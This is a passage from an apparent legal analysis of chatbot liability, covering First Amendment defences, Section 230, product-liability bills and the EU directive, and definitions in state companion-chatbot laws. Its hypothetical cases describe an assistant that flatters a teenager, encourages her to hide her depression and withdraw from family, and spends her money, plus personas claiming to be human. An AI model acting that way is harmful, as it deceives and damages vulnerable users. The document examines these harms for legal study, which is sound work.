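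The digital rights group EFF has a better answer, that people's choices lie behind the output. This is persuasive when a company trains its chatbot to be even-handed about politics, since that is a familiar kind of editorial policy. It is less persuasive for a sentence that nobody at the company wanted or foresaw. The argument is also risky for the company, because if it defends a harmful tendency as an editorial choice, it admits that it chose the tendency, which could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

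The next premise is that listeners have rights whatever the source. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not matter whether the foreign senders had any. That reasoning helps chatbot companies because it does not require a speaker with constitutional rights. But people wrote the material in *Lamont*, so the case does not establish that text without a human author is speech, a question the *Garcia* court left open.

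The listener in *Lamont* also brought the case himself. Character Technologies, by contrast, invoked a dead boy's right to receive messages to defeat his mother's claim that the app had harmed him. Goldman, who otherwise mostly sides with the defendants, was extremely uncomfortable with this. The company can reply that a judgment against it would change the app for all its other users, who are not in court.

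Civil liberties groups worry about those other users. FIRE (2025) told the court that people depend on AI to communicate and find information. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that leaving output unprotected would let governments restrict it by viewpoint. EFF gives the example of a ban on chatbots that criticise the administration. Matthew Bergman, whose law centre represents plaintiffs in these cases, replied that chatbot output isn't meant to communicate a person's thoughts. That reply is inadequate, because such a ban would harm readers whether or not the chatbot had any thoughts to communicate. But Branum's concern is about censorship of ideas, so a court can share it and still treat a missing age check as a defect.

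The last premise is that books and games are not products, so nobody should be strictly liable for the ideas in them. In *Wilson v. Midway Games* (2002), a mother alleged that the video game Mortal Kombat had inspired a player to stab her son. The court dismissed the claim because the harm came from the game's expressive ideas. An Illinois ruling, *Angelilli v. Activision*, extended similar protection to features that plaintiffs call addictive. The court thought calling Roblox addictive was another way of saying its interactive features were engaging.

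Unlike a game or a novel, a chatbot responds in private to what one person has told it. The law already treats some private speech more severely than published speech. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend, by text and phone, to kill himself. The court rejected her First Amendment defence, although her words were plainly speech. The comparison is imperfect because she knew whom she was talking to and what he was planning, while a chatbot company has no particular conversation in mind. Still, a court could hold that a chatbot's output is speech and find the company liable for it.

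### Design and content on four hard examples

The *Garcia* court and the social media court both avoided much of this by separating an app's design from the ideas it carries. The *Supplementary Report* (2026) from JCOTS, Virginia's technology commission, likewise advises legislators to regulate design features rather than content. Goldman calls the distinction illusory, arguing that an app's design is part of its developer's expression and that nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does.

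It helps to ask whether a judge could describe the alleged defect without objecting to any message. The following four features of a chatbot illustrate this.

- A persona, such as the *Game of Thrones* character that Sewell Setzer talked to, has a strong claim to protection. Novelists and game writers also invent characters, and Character.AI's users wrote many of the Characters themselves. The claim is much weaker when the persona insists that it is a real person. This is a false statement about what the company is supplying, and the law has long restricted false statements to customers.
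- A judge could describe persistent memory fully without mentioning any message: what the system stores, for how long, and whether the user can delete it. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law on addictive feeds for minors, and called personalised feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reports. Memory also reflects what a user has disclosed. But a feed arranges existing posts, while an assistant uses its memory to write new sentences, so the comparison works better for the storage than for the replies.
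- Suppose the student with the homework assistant writes that she is right to stop speaking to her parents, and the assistant calls this wise. A lawsuit over that flattering reply would ask the court to punish an opinion. A lawsuit over training that rewards agreement would not, because the assistant would have praised her just as warmly for the opposite decision.
- A suicide-prevention refusal, in which the chatbot declines a request and gives the number of a crisis line, consists entirely of words that the company chose for their meaning. If a state prohibited such refusals, the company would have an excellent First Amendment objection. Yet Garcia complained that Character.AI lacked guardrails of this kind, and the court let her claim continue as one about design.

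The refusal is the hardest of the four features to classify. Requiring a system that detects a crisis and interrupts the conversation resembles requiring a smoke alarm, but dictating what the chatbot must then say resembles compelled speech. This suggests that the distinction between design and content is more useful for choosing a remedy than for classifying features. A judge who finds a guardrail inadequate could order the company to make it work but let the company choose the wording.

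Goldman also argues that an app cannot be defective for lacking something the Constitution forbids the government to require. The argument is good in principle, but its strength depends on what the Constitution forbids, and courts have shifted their position on that since Goldman wrote.

### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable as a publisher for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its message boards. The ruling gave online services a reason to stop moderating. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, under which courts generally cannot hold online services liable as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. They can still hold a service liable for information it developed itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains. The rule makes sense for a site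 with millions of users, which cannot check every post and might otherwise remove anything risky.

This rule fits generated text badly because no other person wrote it. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. A company whose model generated a sentence seems at least partly responsible for it. The plaintiff in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, the lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, makes this argument in her complaint, before OpenAI has had a chance to raise a Section 230 defence.

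Justice Gorsuch made a similar point during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, according to GZERO Media. He said that artificial intelligence generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking or analysing existing content, but this was only a comment from the bench. Character Technologies had not relied on Section 230 in *Garcia*, according to Fortune (2025). A lawyer interviewed by Fortune took this as a sign that the industry doubts the defence. The lawyer said that Section 230 "almost certainly" does not cover AI-generated content, though no court had definitively settled the question.

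A company would have a better case for immunity if somebody else supplied most of the harmful content. The easiest example is a chatbot that quotes a web page word for word. The case is mixed when another user wrote a Character's personality, or when a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards. Jess Miers, a law professor quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), thinks it is hard to justify liability when the company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. Goldman has suggested that the law might come to treat the user and the model as co-creators.

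None of this would help much in the student's case, because the advice came from the assistant, even though she had described her worries to it. Nor can a company say that all the model's output comes from other people just because the model learned from their writing. Newspaper columnists also learn to write by reading other people, and their columns are still their own work.

The two defences can conflict. A company that claims its own right to speak must say that the output is its expression, but Section 230 applies only if the output is someone else's. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to reason that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and that Section 230 therefore did not cover them. A chatbot company can avoid this conflict by relying only on its users' First Amendment rights.

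If Section 230 does not apply, people suing chatbot companies will have an advantage over people suing social networks, because they may have to exclude very little from their claims. The court in the social media case had to exclude several features, including recommendation algorithms, before it reached product liability.

### How speech law limits chatbot statutes

The First Amendment restricts legislatures as well as courts. A law that targets speech for its content must normally serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass that test. Courts are more lenient towards laws that regulate commercial speech or require businesses to state plain facts, so which test a court applies often decides the case.

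The most common duty in chatbot laws, telling users they are talking to an AI, is probably the safest from a First Amendment challenge. All twelve laws reviewed in Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026) require it. The disclosure states a fact about what the company supplies, and hardly anyone disputes that fact. A federal court in New York has dismissed a challenge to a comparable law, which requires businesses to disclose that an algorithm set a personalised price. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* treats that decision and another as signs that courts will apply the milder test for commercial speech to AI disclosure duties.

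Health warnings are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges because they can state a contested opinion. In 2025 a federal judge blocked Colorado's required warning for young social media users, and the case is on appeal. The trade group NetChoice (2026) cites that ruling in its lawsuit against a similar Minnesota law. It has also sued over New York's warning labels, as Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports. California's SB 243 requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. This disclosure is closer to a warning than to a plain fact, and the law's required reminder to take a break is closer to advice.

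The law on age checks has changed quickly. In May 2025 Goldman wrote that the First Amendment categorically prohibited the government from requiring age checks online. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites verify users' ages. That August it let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a challenge continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). In June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio in a case over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis's blog Techdirt attributes that ruling to moral panic.

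Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, concludes that states have a strong basis for requiring age checks on chatbots, and he considers chatbots less like public squares than social media. His conclusion may be too confident. The Texas case concerned sexual material that minors have no right to see, but a 16-year-old can lawfully read most of what a general assistant writes. Georgia's law is closer to the Texas one because it requires companies to estimate ages only in proportion to the risk that minors will reach sexually explicit features, whereas Colorado's duty has no such limit.

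The GUARD Act, a bill that a US Senate committee approved in May 2026, would go further. Its official title begins *To require artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification* (2026). The text reproduced by Bill Sponsor includes a finding that protecting children from chatbots that simulate human interaction without accountability is a "compelling governmental interest". The bill's sponsors evidently expect a court to apply the strict test, but a judge need not accept the finding. A column in The Blaze argues that the bill interferes with developers' editorial decisions and with people's right to receive lawful expression.

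The social media court accepted that the lack of a session time limit could be a product defect. But in February 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked Virginia's one-hour default limit on social media for under-16s because the challengers were likely to win on First Amendment grounds (Kalau, 2026, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*). If that reasoning survives, a company could argue that a jury should not penalise it for omitting a limit that the state may not impose. A plaintiff could answer that optional or parent-controlled limits would have been enough.

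Bans on particular outputs carry the greatest constitutional risk. Laws requiring companies to block sexually explicit material for minors have the most support in precedent. Colorado also requires reasonable measures against replies that simulate emotional dependence or isolation from real-world support. A court might compare this to California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2011. Colorado can answer that it regulates how a company designs and tests its system, and its attorney general has proposed rules that would take testing and monitoring into account. Connecticut has taken a bigger risk by forbidding companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Because a language model can produce almost anything, a strict reading of that ban could keep minors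 from a great deal of harmless conversation.

Companies have begun to challenge AI laws on these grounds. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its law on high-risk AI systems, arguing that the law would force it to change what its chatbot, Grok, writes about racial justice. In July xAI sued Minnesota over a ban on "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to images of people. The ban carries a penalty of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused to block the ban on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes the judge as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. The judge did not discuss whether the ban violates the First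 Amendment, and xAI has appealed. Nine of the twelve companion chatbot laws take effect only in 2027, and the Minnesota ruling gives any company that wants to block one of them good reason to sue early.

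## Laws that declare chatbots and software to be products

A legislature can settle whether chatbots and other software are products by writing a definition into law. Every court in the jurisdiction must then apply it, and companies know the rule before anyone is hurt. In the United States, the definition may not end the dispute, because a company can still raise the First Amendment, which overrides any conflicting statute. How much an injured person still has to prove depends on the liability rules that accompany the definition, and these differ a lot among current proposals.

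### New Jersey's A5607

Assembly members Cody Miller, Marisa Sweeney and Joe Danielsen introduced Bill A5607 in New Jersey on October 5, 2026. Pizarro (2026) reproduces the official statement on the bill in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*. According to the statement, a chatbot counts as a product in a product liability action, and its provider has a duty to ensure that its use does not injure a user. Giella explains that the provider could be liable even if it took all reasonable care, and even if the user got the chatbot from another business. The bill covers customer service and productivity chatbots as well as companions, so it would apply to the student's assistant whatever she used it for.

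The definition would change New Jersey law directly. The state's product liability statute does not define "product", and a federal appeals court interpreting that statute in *Rodgers v. Christie* refused to treat a risk model as one.

The bill would also bar providers from selling chat logs, the records of what users type and what the chatbot replies, and from keeping them for more than two years unless the law required it. It would restrict the use of logs for advertising and profiling, and let users download their own logs at any time. Each violation would carry a $5,000 civil penalty. A user harmed by a violation of certain provisions could also sue for actual damages or $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

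The two-year limit on keeping conversations could undermine the liability rules. New Jersey normally gives injured people two years to sue, but for a minor that period starts at 18. The student could therefore sue at 19 over conversations she had at 16, but the company would normally have deleted them by then. The only record might be copies she had downloaded herself, and few teenagers would think to do that.

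A committee approved the bill 5–1 on October 19, with one abstention. Pizarro reports that questions remained about the bill's effectiveness and geographic scope. In mid-November it was before the Assembly Appropriations Committee and still needed the approval of both chambers and the governor.

### The model bill and its missing word

A5607 is based on *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. In it, Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) argue that chatbots are "products, not people" and compare a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to deploy.

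Both examples involve a defective product, but the model bill's liability clause doesn't mention defects. It makes a provider pay for "any injury" that its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care and had no contract with the user. The provisions on care and contract closely follow the 1965 *Restatement*, which applied them only to products in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Read literally, the clause goes well beyond ordinary strict liability, under which a knife maker does not pay when a cook cuts a finger on a sound knife.

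A judge might still require a defect, since the next clause places chatbots under product liability law. But judges usually assume that each clause of a statute has its own effect, and this one would have little if it only repeated existing law. New Jersey's legislators could remove the doubt by adding the word "defective".

The organisations published one version in January 2026 and another in June. A5607 mostly follows the January text, including its monthly risk assessments. In that text, Winters and colleagues allowed providers to keep chat logs for ten years, which the June version reduces to five. The June version also requires providers to disable any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of certain harms for users they know or should know are minors. These harms include emotional dependence, which covers relying on a chatbot as a primary source of emotional support. The student's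 nightly conversations might well meet that definition. This rule would require the company to act before she became ill, which neither of A5607's liability rules does.

Illinois's HB5044, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), contains nearly the same liability clause. In July, Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal bill that builds on the model (EPIC, 2026).

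### The AI LEAD Act

An earlier federal bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, keeps the defect requirement. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025. It covers almost every kind of AI system. An injured person can win against a developer by proving careless design, careless warnings, a broken express promise about the product, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition, which is the only one of the four grounds that carries strict liability.

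The bill defines "design" to include the choice of training data, the training itself and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the system, so a company could not easily argue that nobody designed its chatbot to flatter people. A plaintiff claiming careless design would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, unless the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable". Oddly, the bill does not attach this requirement to the strict liability claim. If courts took that literally, the claim that requires no carelessness would also need less proof about the design.

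| | New Jersey A5607 | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Chatbots | Almost all AI systems |
| Must the plaintiff prove a defect? | Unclear | Yes, for strict liability |
| Harm covered | "Injury", which the official statement does not define | Includes emotional distress and financial loss |
| Can the company exclude liability in its terms of use? | The official statement does not address this | No |
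| Can it apply to harm before enactment? | The official statement does not address this | Yes, if the lawsuit starts afterwards |

Under the AI LEAD Act, the student could claim for emotional distress and for the $400 the assistant spent. Because she is under 18, the law would presume that the assistant's risks were not obvious to her, and the four-year deadline for suing would not start until she was an adult. More controversially, companies would face new liability for systems they had already released. The National Law Review points out that this could raise concerns about fairness and due process.

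The bill has made no visible progress. The latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* is the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though members of the next Congress could reintroduce it.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than any American legislature by defining software in general as a product. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026.

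Under the directive, software is a product even when it runs on the company's computers and the customer only accesses it online. The preamble names AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers. Software counts as a product whether or not the user pays, provided the company supplies it commercially. The American argument that a chatbot is a service because the user never acquires anything would therefore fail.

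The directive does not cover services as such, but it treats a digital service as part of a product if the product cannot perform one of its functions without the service and the manufacturer controls or authorises the connection. If a toy bear talks to children through another company's chatbot, the toy maker could be liable for a defect in the chatbot as well as in the bear. A human tutor consulted through a separate website would still be providing a service.

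Each member state must write the directive's rules into national law by December 9, 2026. States may not make the rules stricter or more lenient, except where the directive allows it. Missed deadlines are common, and it is unclear how many of the 27 states will meet this one. In September 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against nearly all member states over other directives, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). A directive cannot by itself create duties for a private company, so an injured user in a country that is late would depend on older national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

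The start date may exclude many existing chatbots at first. If the company released the student's assistant in 2024, it can argue that the 1985 law still applies. Her lawyers would have to show that a later update modified the assistant so substantially that it became a new product. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, the update must have changed the assistant's performance, purpose or type in a way the company did not foresee in its original risk assessment. It must also have created a new hazard, changed the existing one or increased the risk. Adding a voice and long-term memory to a homework assistant might meet this test. The company would have a better defence if it had listed both as likely additions in that assessment.

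### The student's case in Europe

Suppose the student lives in Dublin, the assistant reached the market in 2027, and Ireland has adopted the new rules. A doctor has diagnosed her with depression. The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which the preamble describes as damage that affects a person's general state of health and could require treatment. Her diagnosis should qualify. Months of loneliness or dependence without a diagnosis probably would not, and neither would the money the assistant spent, because the directive excludes purely financial loss.

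She must then show that the assistant was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The court would consider how people could foreseeably use it, including how children behave, and not only what the company advertised. The company would struggle to argue that nobody could have predicted a teenager would confide in a patient, human-sounding assistant. A warning in the terms of use would not excuse an otherwise defective design. She wouldn't have to name a reasonable alternative design, which the American *Restatement* requires, but the existence of a safer assistant would not by itself prove a defect.

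**Evidence.** Outsiders rarely know how a company tested its system. Once the student presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. She could ask for its tests of long conversations with minors, and the court could require the company to explain them in an understandable form. If the company refused to comply, the court would presume that the assistant was defective. The company could also ask her to disclose evidence, including messages or medical records that she would rather keep private.

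**Presumptions.** The court must also presume a defect if the assistant broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If she proves a defect that typically causes this kind of harm, the court must presume that it caused her depression. If technical complexity makes the defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, she needs to show only that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

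This could make statistical evidence more useful than it is in an American court. In the earlier example, the original assistant encouraged her to hide her illness in 300 of 1,000 replays, compared with 100 for a safer version, so about two-thirds of the encouraging replies would not have occurred with the safer version. That is decent evidence that the design likely produced the reply she received, but weaker evidence that the reply made her ill.

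The company's six months of testing would not be enough for a defence. It would have to prove that the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect while it still controlled the assistant. It keeps control for as long as it can issue updates, so research published after the release could defeat this defence. Member states may also remove the defence for particular types of product. The company could not exclude its liability by contract. It could seek a reduction for the student's own fault, but the directive does not allow one for the acts or omissions of third parties, which seems to include her parents' failure to notice.

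### Whether bad information alone is a defect

The directive's preamble excludes information from its definition of a product, and gives media files and e-books as examples of content the rules do not cover. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

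If the assistant tells the student the wrong dose of a painkiller, the company will rely on *Krone*. She could reply that a newspaper prints the same article for everybody, while the assistant's software generated the dose in answer to her question. The preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". It also lists the supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a service that can form part of a product, although traffic data is information.

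Her reply is strong but may go too far, because everything a chatbot writes results from running software, so the exclusion of information would never protect a chatbot company. Courts need a narrower rule, and the most sensible one would separate a false statement from a failure in how the system handles a type of situation. An assistant that repeats one wrong dose from an unreliable web page is similar to the newspaper. If it gives dosage information to children without safeguards, or encourages a depressed teenager to conceal her illness for months, the complaint concerns how the software works. This rule would bring most of the student's case under the directive but leave it unclear whether a single bad answer is covered.

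The exclusion appears only in the directive's preamble, which guides the interpretation of the binding articles, so the Court of Justice will probably have to decide how far it extends. The New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025) would avoid this problem by making companies liable when misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information from a chatbot causes demonstrable harm. This would be clearer for users, but it would invite a First Amendment challenge because liability would depend on what the chatbot said.

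### The case against strict liability

Industry groups object to the product label. In testimony against the Illinois bill, NetChoice called the label the bill's "core error" and argued that fraud and negligence laws already hold bad actors accountable without punishing responsible developers. Strict liability does impose costs on careful companies, including insurance and legal defense, and a small developer will find these harder to bear than Google will. But when a careful company doesn't pay for an injury, the injured user does, and she usually has less money and no control over the design.

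A more serious objection is that companies might withdraw helpful features. Suppose a feature that remembers users' troubles and asks about them later is worth $30 million a year to its users and earns the company $6 million, but also causes $10 million of psychological harm that no reasonable redesign could prevent. If the company had to pay for every injury, it would lose $4 million a year and might withdraw the feature, even though it does more good than harm. Under a rule that requires a defect and weighs risks against benefits, the company would probably not be liable and could keep the feature, but the people it harmed would receive no compensation.

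Supporters of strict liability can reply that the company could charge users more, since users value the feature at far more than the $4 million shortfall. That works for a paid product, but many people use chatbots for free, and those who most need someone to talk to may be the least able to pay. The objection is therefore strong against the model bill's literal wording but much weaker against the AI LEAD Act and the EU directive, which both require a defect.

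Companies might also respond by making their chatbots refuse to discuss distress. In 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that harmful conversations were impossible. He thought it could keep minors from using AI altogether, and Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* makes the same argument. A duty to "ensure" that no user is injured carries a similar risk. Liability should in principle also discourage companies from letting their chatbots abandon someone in crisis, but a plaintiff can more easily blame a harmful message in the chat log than prove that a conversation the chatbot refused to have would have prevented the harm.

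Suicide cases raise a further problem because a suicide usually has several causes, and American courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's suicide. Critics fear that a jury reading distressing messages after a death will overlook depression, family conflict or an earlier attempt. The risk is real, but it also exists in negligence cases, since the plaintiff has to prove causation either way. The EU's presumptions reduce that burden, so European courts will need to decide carefully which harms a defect "typically" causes. There is still little evidence about how often a particular chatbot feature leads to suicide.

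Product law also assumes a fairly fixed design. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points out that an AI system can change after release, and that developers, data providers, deployers and users may all affect it. The EU deals with this by holding the manufacturer responsible for as long as it controls updates. This seems fair for a chatbot that one company runs centrally, but it is harder to apply when a developer releases a model that anyone can download and alter.

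### A duty of care without the product label

A legislature can impose safety duties without deciding whether a chatbot is a product. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require chatbot developers and deployers to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. Companies would have to test their systems for risks to minors and publish the results. If a minor was still harmed, the courts would decide whether the company had taken reasonable care.

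Such a law would settle that the company owed the student a duty. It could also help her before she became ill, because a company that had to test long conversations with 16-year-olds might find that its assistant encouraged them to withdraw from their families, and would then have to fix this. But if she were injured anyway, she would have to prove that the company was careless, and its six months of testing might defeat her claim. A duty limited to minors would also not help an adult with the same depression and chat history.

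Prevention matters because a right to damages is worth little against a company that cannot pay them, and Character.AI, the group's own example, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. But how much a duty of care requires depends on how "reasonable" is interpreted. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 per violation for failing to prevent specified harmful conduct, but Giella reports that a company could defend itself by showing that it had made reasonable efforts. Without detailed standards, a large company could cite many tests that never examined the dangerous conversations.

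Legislatures can combine the two approaches. The AI LEAD Act would treat an AI system that breaks an applicable safety rule as defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. The EU directive creates a similar presumption, which the company can rebut. A law requiring tests and precautions could therefore protect the student while she uses the assistant. If the company broke that law and she was harmed as a result, her product liability claim would be much easier to prove.

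## How laws define a companion chatbot, and what duties follow

Most of the precautions that American law now requires of chatbot companies come from companion chatbot laws. Tobey and colleagues counted twelve such state laws in September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. California and New York have each since passed a second law with stricter rules for minors, and both also take effect in 2027.

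The duties are fairly similar from state to state. Eichen and Leong (2026) find in *Chatbot laws* that the laws differ most in which chatbots they cover, so the student's assistant can count as a companion in one state and fall outside the law in another. In every state, the company that offers the chatbot to the public is responsible, even if another company built the underlying model.

### California: what a chatbot can do

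The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that has a natural language interface, gives adaptive, human-like responses, and is capable of meeting a user's social needs. Any chatbot built on a current language model meets the first two criteria, so a dispute would be about the third.

The statute does not define "social needs". It mentions "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, but it does not define these terms either, as Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight*, a law firm's comparison of the California and New York laws, points out. It is also unclear whether a chatbot needs both features, because they follow the word "including", which legislators often use to introduce examples. If they are only examples, a chatbot with no memory that met social needs in some other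 way could still be a companion. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, treat the ability to recall past interactions as necessary. Their reading is more sensible, because otherwise one friendly exchange with a search engine might be enough to make it a companion. Even so, they expect the definition to capture some general-purpose chatbots.

An investigator outside the company could easily test whether an assistant meets this definition by telling it about a quarrel with a friend, coming back the next evening, and seeing whether it remembers the quarrel and responds with warmth. The company's website, advertising and internal emails would hardly matter, so a company that wants to avoid the definition has to change the system, for example by removing its memory of earlier conversations. However, it is uncertain which systems the definition covers, because people differ in what meets their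 social needs. The statute refers to "a user's" needs, and a judge who reads that literally might accept proof from a single lonely user.

### New York: how a chatbot behaves

New York's first companion law has a narrower definition. In the text published by the New York State Senate, an AI companion is a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship by doing the following:

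- retaining information about earlier sessions and the user's preferences, to personalise the interaction and encourage further use
- asking unprompted emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user
- sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user

The word "and" joins the items, so the state must prove all of them. The student's assistant remembers her and talks with her about her life, so the state would still have to prove that it asks unprompted emotional questions. If she writes that she is dreading an exam and the assistant asks what worries her most, the company will call this a direct response. But if she asks about photosynthesis and the assistant asks whether she still feels lonely, the question is plainly unprompted. The attorney general would have to find exchanges like the second one in users' chat logs.

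A company could therefore stay outside the first New York law by training its assistant never to bring up a user's feelings unprompted. That might do some good, since asking about feelings encourages people to confide. But such an assistant can still become someone's closest confidant, and the law would not require it to have a crisis protocol, which seems to be the definition's main weakness.

Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, a chart of state and federal bills, classify New York's definition as based on behaviour, but the word "designed" also makes intent relevant. A company could argue that its model learned during training to ask about users' feelings, without anyone planning it. A court might reply that if the company noticed this behaviour in testing and released the model anyway, it made the behaviour part of the design.

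### The GUARD Act: from intent to behaviour

The GUARD Act, the federal bill that would require age checks, originally defined an AI companion by intent. The version senators introduced in October 2025 described it as a chatbot "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, therapeutic communication or other emotional interaction. To prove that intent, the government would want product plans, training objectives and advertisements. The company holds much of that evidence, and careful lawyers can keep the word "companion" out of it.

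The Senate Judiciary Committee deleted this definition. The version it sent to the full Senate, printed in the U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2025), covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction in either of two ways. The first is to show persistent affection or attachment towards the user, or to engage in interactions "involving emotional disclosures from the user". The second is to present a lasting persona and hold itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity", which the bill does not define. The Characters on Character.AI easily meet the persona test.

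The phrase about emotional disclosures is more troublesome because it depends partly on what the user does. A homework assistant might become an AI companion when a student starts to confide in it and it responds with sympathy. The bill does not specify whether the assistant would then be a companion for that student alone or for all its users.

This uncertainty matters more than a similar one would in California, because the GUARD Act bars companies from letting minors use AI companions. Companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until they had verified that its owner was an adult. A company that mistakenly treated its assistant as a tool would risk penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. A cautious company might block teenagers from an assistant that most of them use for schoolwork such as algebra.

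### Any chatbot that simulates conversation

Eichen and Leong describe the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska as covering every conversational AI service that is open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation. These laws do not require any sign of a relationship, so to decide whether a product is covered, an official would mostly need to open it and type something. The word "primarily" leaves some room for argument about a shopping site or a word processor with a chat window, but hardly any about ChatGPT or the student's assistant.

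Lawyers disagree about whether Connecticut belongs in this group. Tobey and colleagues include it, while Eichen and Leong name only the other four states. This matters because Connecticut forbids companies to offer some covered chatbots to minors. The ban mainly concerns companions if the definition requires a simulated relationship, but otherwise it could apply to almost any general assistant.

New York's second law is broader still. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The definition doesn't mention relationships, emotions or human-likeness. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier draft would cover every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface, including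 homework tools and coding assistants. The blog Bot Mutiny, in its summary *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), considers it unsettled whether the signed version covers general-purpose chatbots. No court has ruled on this, but the wording leaves the provider of a general assistant little room to argue that the assistant is exempt.

| Definition | What the state or a plaintiff must show | Best evidence | The student's assistant |
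|---|---|---|---|
| California, both laws | It can meet a user's social needs | Test conversations over several days | Probably covered |
| New York, first law | Its design simulates a relationship through memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Chat logs and design documents | Covered only if it raises her feelings unprompted |
| GUARD Act, original | Its makers designed it to encourage or facilitate simulated companionship or similar interaction | Plans, training objectives and advertising | Depends on the company's documents |
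| GUARD Act, amended | It simulates a relationship or emotional interaction, through attachment, emotional disclosures or a persona | Chat logs | Probably covered once she confides in it |
| Colorado, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | It is public and primarily simulates human conversation | The product itself | Almost certainly covered |
| New York, second law | It is generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive responses | The product itself | Almost certainly covered |

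Gluck and Fryc list bills in Utah and Nebraska that would cover only chatbots that have at least a million monthly users, give human-like responses and are likely to attract minors. The user threshold would spare small companies, but it would also exclude an app with 50,000 users, even though a teenager can be just as attached to it.

New York's combination of a narrow and a broad definition is more promising. Chatbots that meet the narrow definition must have a crisis protocol and remind users of all ages that they are not talking to a human. Those that meet the broad one must leave out certain features for minors. The crisis protocol would have been better under the broad definition, since people tell general assistants about suicidal thoughts too, and a referral to a crisis line is easy to provide.

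### Disclosures and crisis protocols

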